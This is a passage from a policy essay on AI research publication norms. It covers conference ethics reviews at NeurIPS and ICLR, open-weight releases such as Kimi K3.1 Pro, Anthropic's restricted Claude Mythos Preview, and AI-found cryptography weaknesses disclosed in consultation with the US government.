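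NeurIPS also let reviewers flag papers for ethical concerns. It had a pool of 22 ethics reviewers that year, according to Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference sent these reviewers 13 papers with strong technical reviews. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

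In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed negative effects on society, because authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. It also expanded the ethics review to 105 reviewers and made it gentler. The chairs, Bengio, Raji and colleagues, described its purpose as "educational, not prohibitive" in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference accepted eight papers conditionally and rejected one, whose authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. Common concerns included text generators that might be used in misinformation campaigns, which was the original worry about GPT-2. The ethics reviewers often asked only for more discussion, but in other cases they wanted substantial changes, such as new experiments or limits on distributing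 data or code. Those limits are the closest NeurIPS came to the norm Crootof had in mind.

Reviewers often disagreed about which papers to flag. NeurIPS had two independent committees assess the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists, which is still more than the roughly 0.6 expected by chance. Among papers with two specialist ethics reviews, the two reviewers agreed there was no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and disagreed about whether there was one in another 26%. A numerical threshold like the Montreal institute's would depend on similarly variable judgements.

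NeurIPS reported that its 2022 review confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions, of which only four were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

### The rules in 2026 and their effect

NeurIPS (2026), in its *Main Track Handbook*, still requires the checklist but not a separate section on broader impacts. Its code of ethics does include the publication norm that researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct. That safeguard is mild, since a malicious user can accept a code of conduct and ignore it. Under the same code of ethics, researchers who release their work should also make available what outsiders need to examine it, including a system's weights. The code doesn't explain how to choose when these two aims conflict. NeurIPS can reject papers that violate the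 code, or revoke their publication later.

The checklist requires little. According to the official instructions attached to the conference paper *FormCoach* (2025), NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist, but answering "No" to a question is generally not grounds for rejection, and one or two sentences of justification are enough. *ARA* (2026), a paper on checking whether research is reproducible, answers the question about the code of ethics by stating that its authors read and followed it. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the checklist as tedious and argues that it does not reach a paper's readers. NeurIPS does publish it with the final paper, but after the references, where few people are likely to look. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) covers 3,214 papers from EMNLP, a language-processing conference with a similar form,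 and finds that authors follow the items on ethics and society less than the others.

Computer security conferences are stricter in some respects. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compared the 2026 rules of six conferences and found that all six can reject a paper that doesn't comply. But only two ask about dual use or misuse, and they either encourage authors to discuss it or require them to under certain conditions.

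ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, adopted a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting and gives reviewers a box to flag ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), which lists ICML among the conferences that have also formalised ethics requirements, used ICLR's public records to examine whether such flags change research. Flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Among the flagged papers that ICLR rejected or their authors withdrew, the team found 446 that reappeared publicly and compared the versions by hand.

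| What authors changed after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording or the discussion of harm | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not change the research itself. Some had made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection. The sample probably understates the effect of flags, because it excludes people who abandoned a project or fixed a paper well enough to get it accepted the first time. Even so, the finding supports Whittlestone and Ovadya's case for assessing risk at the start of a project. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to review ethics before the full paper is written and to make authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

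### Research that bypasses peer review

None of these rules would have applied to GPT-2 unless OpenAI had submitted it to a conference. The Partnership knew that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review, and it asked authors to follow its advice voluntarily in those cases. It still concentrated on papers, because researchers need publications for jobs, grants and prestige. That need gives conferences power over a doctoral student, but much less over a company that can announce a model on its own website and earn money from it. The Partnership noted that some companies had internal reviews but rarely made the details public, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether these reviews considered effects on society.

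By 2023 some leading companies were reconsidering openness. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, cites an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing its findings openly. It also cites a statement by the AI company Anthropic that it rarely published work on improving AI's capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress. Both companies were moving towards the restraint Crootof thought was sometimes right, but each was setting its own policy, which the guests at the 2019 dinner had hoped to avoid. The paper proposes that each laboratory create a board to review catastrophic risks before it publishes research or shares a model. The members would come from the laboratory's own safety and security teams, so outsiders would still have to trust the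 company's account of why it had withheld something.

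## What do open weights and the withheld models and findings of 2026 show?

In 2019 nobody could show that GPT-2 was dangerous. By 2026 AI companies had models that found serious flaws in widely used software and in the mathematics behind encryption. One company published its model's weights anyway, another gave its model only to selected partners, and two withheld research findings after consulting the US government. These decisions test what Crootof wrote about irreversible and gradual releases, false excuses for secrecy, and who should decide.

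### Open weights and irreversibility

Crootof argued for caution partly because a laboratory cannot take back a release. This is less true of a hosted model, because the company keeps the weights and people use the model over the internet. The company can watch for misuse, close accounts, add safeguards or switch the model off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

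No company or government can do this with weights that people have already downloaded, because weights are ordinary computer files. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, take up 1.4 terabytes. The news site Forkast points out that anyone can copy them, run them on machines cut off from the internet and quickly remove the safeguards. But running a model of that size requires expensive hardware, so it is much easier to copy than to use.

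After GPT-2, OpenAI kept its models' weights private and offered GPT-3 through an online interface. Other companies published theirs. Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, 12 days after giving researchers access. Meta released the weights of its language model Llama 2 in 2023, arguing that openness would speed up innovation and let outside developers find and fix problems.

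Supporters of open weights can accept that a release is permanent and still argue that it should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. If criminals can get an equally good model elsewhere, another permanent release adds little harm.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI still warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

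Both sides can use these figures. A supporter of openness can say that attackers already have access to better closed models. But providers of closed models monitor use and block requests, so an open model of the same ability gives attackers a new chance to work unobserved. The marginal risk of a new open model therefore depends heavily on whether one compares it with closed models or with other open ones.

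Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became better at hacking as Moonshot trained it further. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, attributes this partly to security material in the general training data and partly to training exercises about security. Moonshot removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and tested the resulting model on exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores.

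| Model | Tasks solved | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% | No |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival Chinese model | 85.7% | Yes |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Yes |

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It met that aim when judged against DeepSeek's model. The released model scores 4.7 points lower than DeepSeek's, while the unfiltered version would have scored 4.8 points higher. But the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. The filtering lowered the score by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the unfiltered version would have gained over Kimi K3.

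A rule based on the frontier also lets each developer release any model slightly weaker than someone else's. OpenAI's case for releasing the full GPT-2 had a similar flaw. Moonshot's rule sets a limit, but the least cautious developer determines how high that limit is.

Moonshot's other argument is that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that rarely get a security review. This argument is stronger for hacking tools than it was for GPT-2, because defenders can patch software. It is weakest for the older systems, since an organisation that seldom checks its software may also be slow to repair it.

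Moonshot published the weights by early November, and anyone can now download them from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Users can also train the model further, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2, and might restore some of the skills that Moonshot removed. Crootof was right that publication is irreversible, but Moonshot used an option that OpenAI did not use with GPT-2. A developer can change what a model has learned before publishing it, instead of choosing between the whole model and a smaller one.

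### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes it as the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer delayed its general release for fear of harm to society. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that Clark told the US Congress in 2019 that GPT-2's staged release was a prototype for responsible norms, and that he later co-founded Anthropic.

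| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Readers found its articles credible; OpenAI knew of no actual misuse | It found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old |
| Early access | Smaller versions for everyone; larger ones for a few research partners | Eleven named partners, including Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations |
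| Length of restriction | Nine months | About two months |
| What ended it | No strong evidence of misuse, and similar models were already public | Anthropic's confidence in new safeguards |
| What the public got | The full weights | Fable 5, a hosted model that blocks some requests |

Anthropic's evidence was much stronger than OpenAI's, though it had limits. In one test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned flaws into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's previous best model. Understanding AI notes that the test covered only one of the browser's layers of defence, and most successes relied on two flaws that Firefox's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic announced the model, 99% of the flaws it had found in various programs were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not safely publish the details.

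Some outside engineers had noticed a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that security reports written with AI had recently gone from obviously wrong to useful. His account supports the general trend, but he was not describing Mythos Preview in particular.

The delay also had a more definite purpose than GPT-2's. OpenAI could use its nine months to study the model, but had no way to make the public less vulnerable to fake text. Anthropic's partners could repair flaws before attackers found them, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model to help. In the earlier invented example, waiting is worthwhile only because the laboratory learns something, whereas here it could also reduce the harm.

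On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to the vetted partners. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, said the company ended the restriction because it had greater confidence in the guardrails. Anthropic did not cite the number of repairs as the reason. The guardrails are programs that detect high-risk requests, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. In most cases, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead.

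Anthropic said that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any such switch. This figure measures how rarely the guardrails get in ordinary users' way, but the safety of the release depends on how well they stop a determined attacker. Anthropic had also hired or assigned people to attack the guardrails before the release. Because it kept the weights, it can still improve the guardrails, an option OpenAI gave up with GPT-2 when it published the full model's weights in November 2019.

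Any restriction of this kind works only for a limited time. If AISI's gap of four to seven months held for Mythos Preview, open models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026. A company can use that time to get software repaired, as Anthropic tried to do, but restricting its own model cannot stop the capability from becoming available elsewhere.

### Safety, competition and the pretext problem

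Crootof feared that companies would cite safety to justify secrecy that served other interests. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left the model's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Readers could not tell how much each reason counted. In April 2025 the Financial Times, relying on current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal vetting and put a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. The newspaper presented the change mainly as a way to protect Google's competitive position.

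Anthropic had possible commercial reasons to hold back Mythos Preview too. Understanding AI suggests that the company lacked the computing power to serve the model widely. Its annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in April, and it was already limiting customers' use at busy hours. According to a leaked draft announcement, the model was very expensive to run, and partners paid five times the price of Opus 4.6. Restricting access might also have kept rivals from learning from the model, as they had from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months of its release.

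These are a commentator's inferences, and they don't show that Anthropic's safety reasons were false. Later events fit either explanation. By June Anthropic had new guardrails, but it also charged 60% less for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than it had for Mythos Preview, perhaps because such models had become cheaper to serve. It had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release.

Anthropic's safety policy makes its release decisions depend partly on competition. According to Understanding AI, an appendix says that if no other company has released a model with significant capabilities, Anthropic will delay its own until it has a strong argument for going ahead or loses its lead. Anthropic announced this condition in advance, so it isn't a pretext. But the company promises the most restraint when it is ahead, and a rival's release can end that restraint.

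Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's case. Project Glasswing's partners could see whether the model found real flaws in their software, and two of them, Google and Microsoft, compete with Anthropic and had little reason to exaggerate the model's abilities. Other people can examine the flaws as developers fix them. This comes closer to the scrutiny Crootof hoped for than GPT-2's four research partnerships did, but Anthropic chose the partners and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

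The developer Simon Willison responded roughly as Crootof had in mind with her "laugh test". He said that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create buzz, but that he expected Anthropic's caution was warranted. A test like this can establish whether a danger is real, but not whether it was the company's main reason for withholding the model. Figures on computing capacity would help to answer that, but no partner had access to them.

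Commercial interests can also favour openness. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. Moonshot therefore had a reason to publish because of the same kind of shortage that gave Anthropic a reason to withhold. The article also quotes Dean W. Ball, a senior official at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. He warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Crootof's pretext problem should therefore apply to arguments for publishing as well as for secrecy.

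### Who decided about the cryptography findings?

Anthropic published some of its cryptography research in 2026 and withheld some. In July it released an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, consulted academics and sent advance copies to the US government and industry.

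Anthropic followed a similar procedure in November with papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two American standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum method of attack. Otto reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the government on 16 November and published the papers two weeks later.

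CIRG, a new review group of 21 cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the method is an advance in theory but not a practical threat. It found that if engineers scaled up the standards, security against quantum attack would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. But at the sizes in actual use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older ones, which are already far out of reach. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explained the next day that the standards were not broken. Open publication worked well here, but the stakes were low because nobody could use the attack.

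The harder case became public in December, when Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

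The American biosecurity board first recommended publishing the bird flu results without the methods, a plan that failed partly because public health laboratories needed the details. In this case, most defenders don't need the details, since they can switch to the post-quantum standards without knowing how the attack works. But the switch is slow. Even after speeding up their plans, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The fix is harder than a software patch but easier than replacing every lock in a building.

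Only a few outsiders have been able to check the findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on "a big deal" but could not give all the details. These statements make it unlikely that the companies invented the danger, but independent cryptographers cannot use them to judge how serious it is or to confirm that the newer standards do not share the weakness.

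*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) treats how to disclose a discovery and whether to slow research as separate decisions. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks discoveries that threaten systems in use call for careful disclosure, especially when engineers need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument does not depend on it.

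The joint statement cites her view that slowing research will not stop adversaries, and does not mention a pause. Yet on 6 December *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government had asked the laboratories to pause such work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. A day later *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. One of these sources said Anthropic had done so in October.

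The Reuters report is more specific, but the companies have not confirmed it. November's lattice papers do not contradict it, because a company can stop new work and still publish finished results. If the report is correct, the companies were endorsing Goldwasser's argument while doing what she argued against.

The NSA is also considering lasting rules, which, according to Geo News, might require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such research and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, replied that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not. One of the unnamed sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

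Under the cryptographers' earlier agreement with the NSA, authors could ignore the agency's advice or appeal to a committee. Nobody has announced an equivalent for AI companies. An independent judge would be useful because the NSA both makes and breaks codes, so it may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. The agency's public call in December to adopt safer encryption suggests that it put defence first this time.

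The US government has gained influence over whole models too. The Lawfare article describes an executive order of June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of the government's caution over encryption, but admits that it is not entirely clear why officials hide the heavier regulation. Crootof relied on public criticism to expose bad reasons for secrecy, but critics cannot do that when the government does not reveal which models it has stopped or why.
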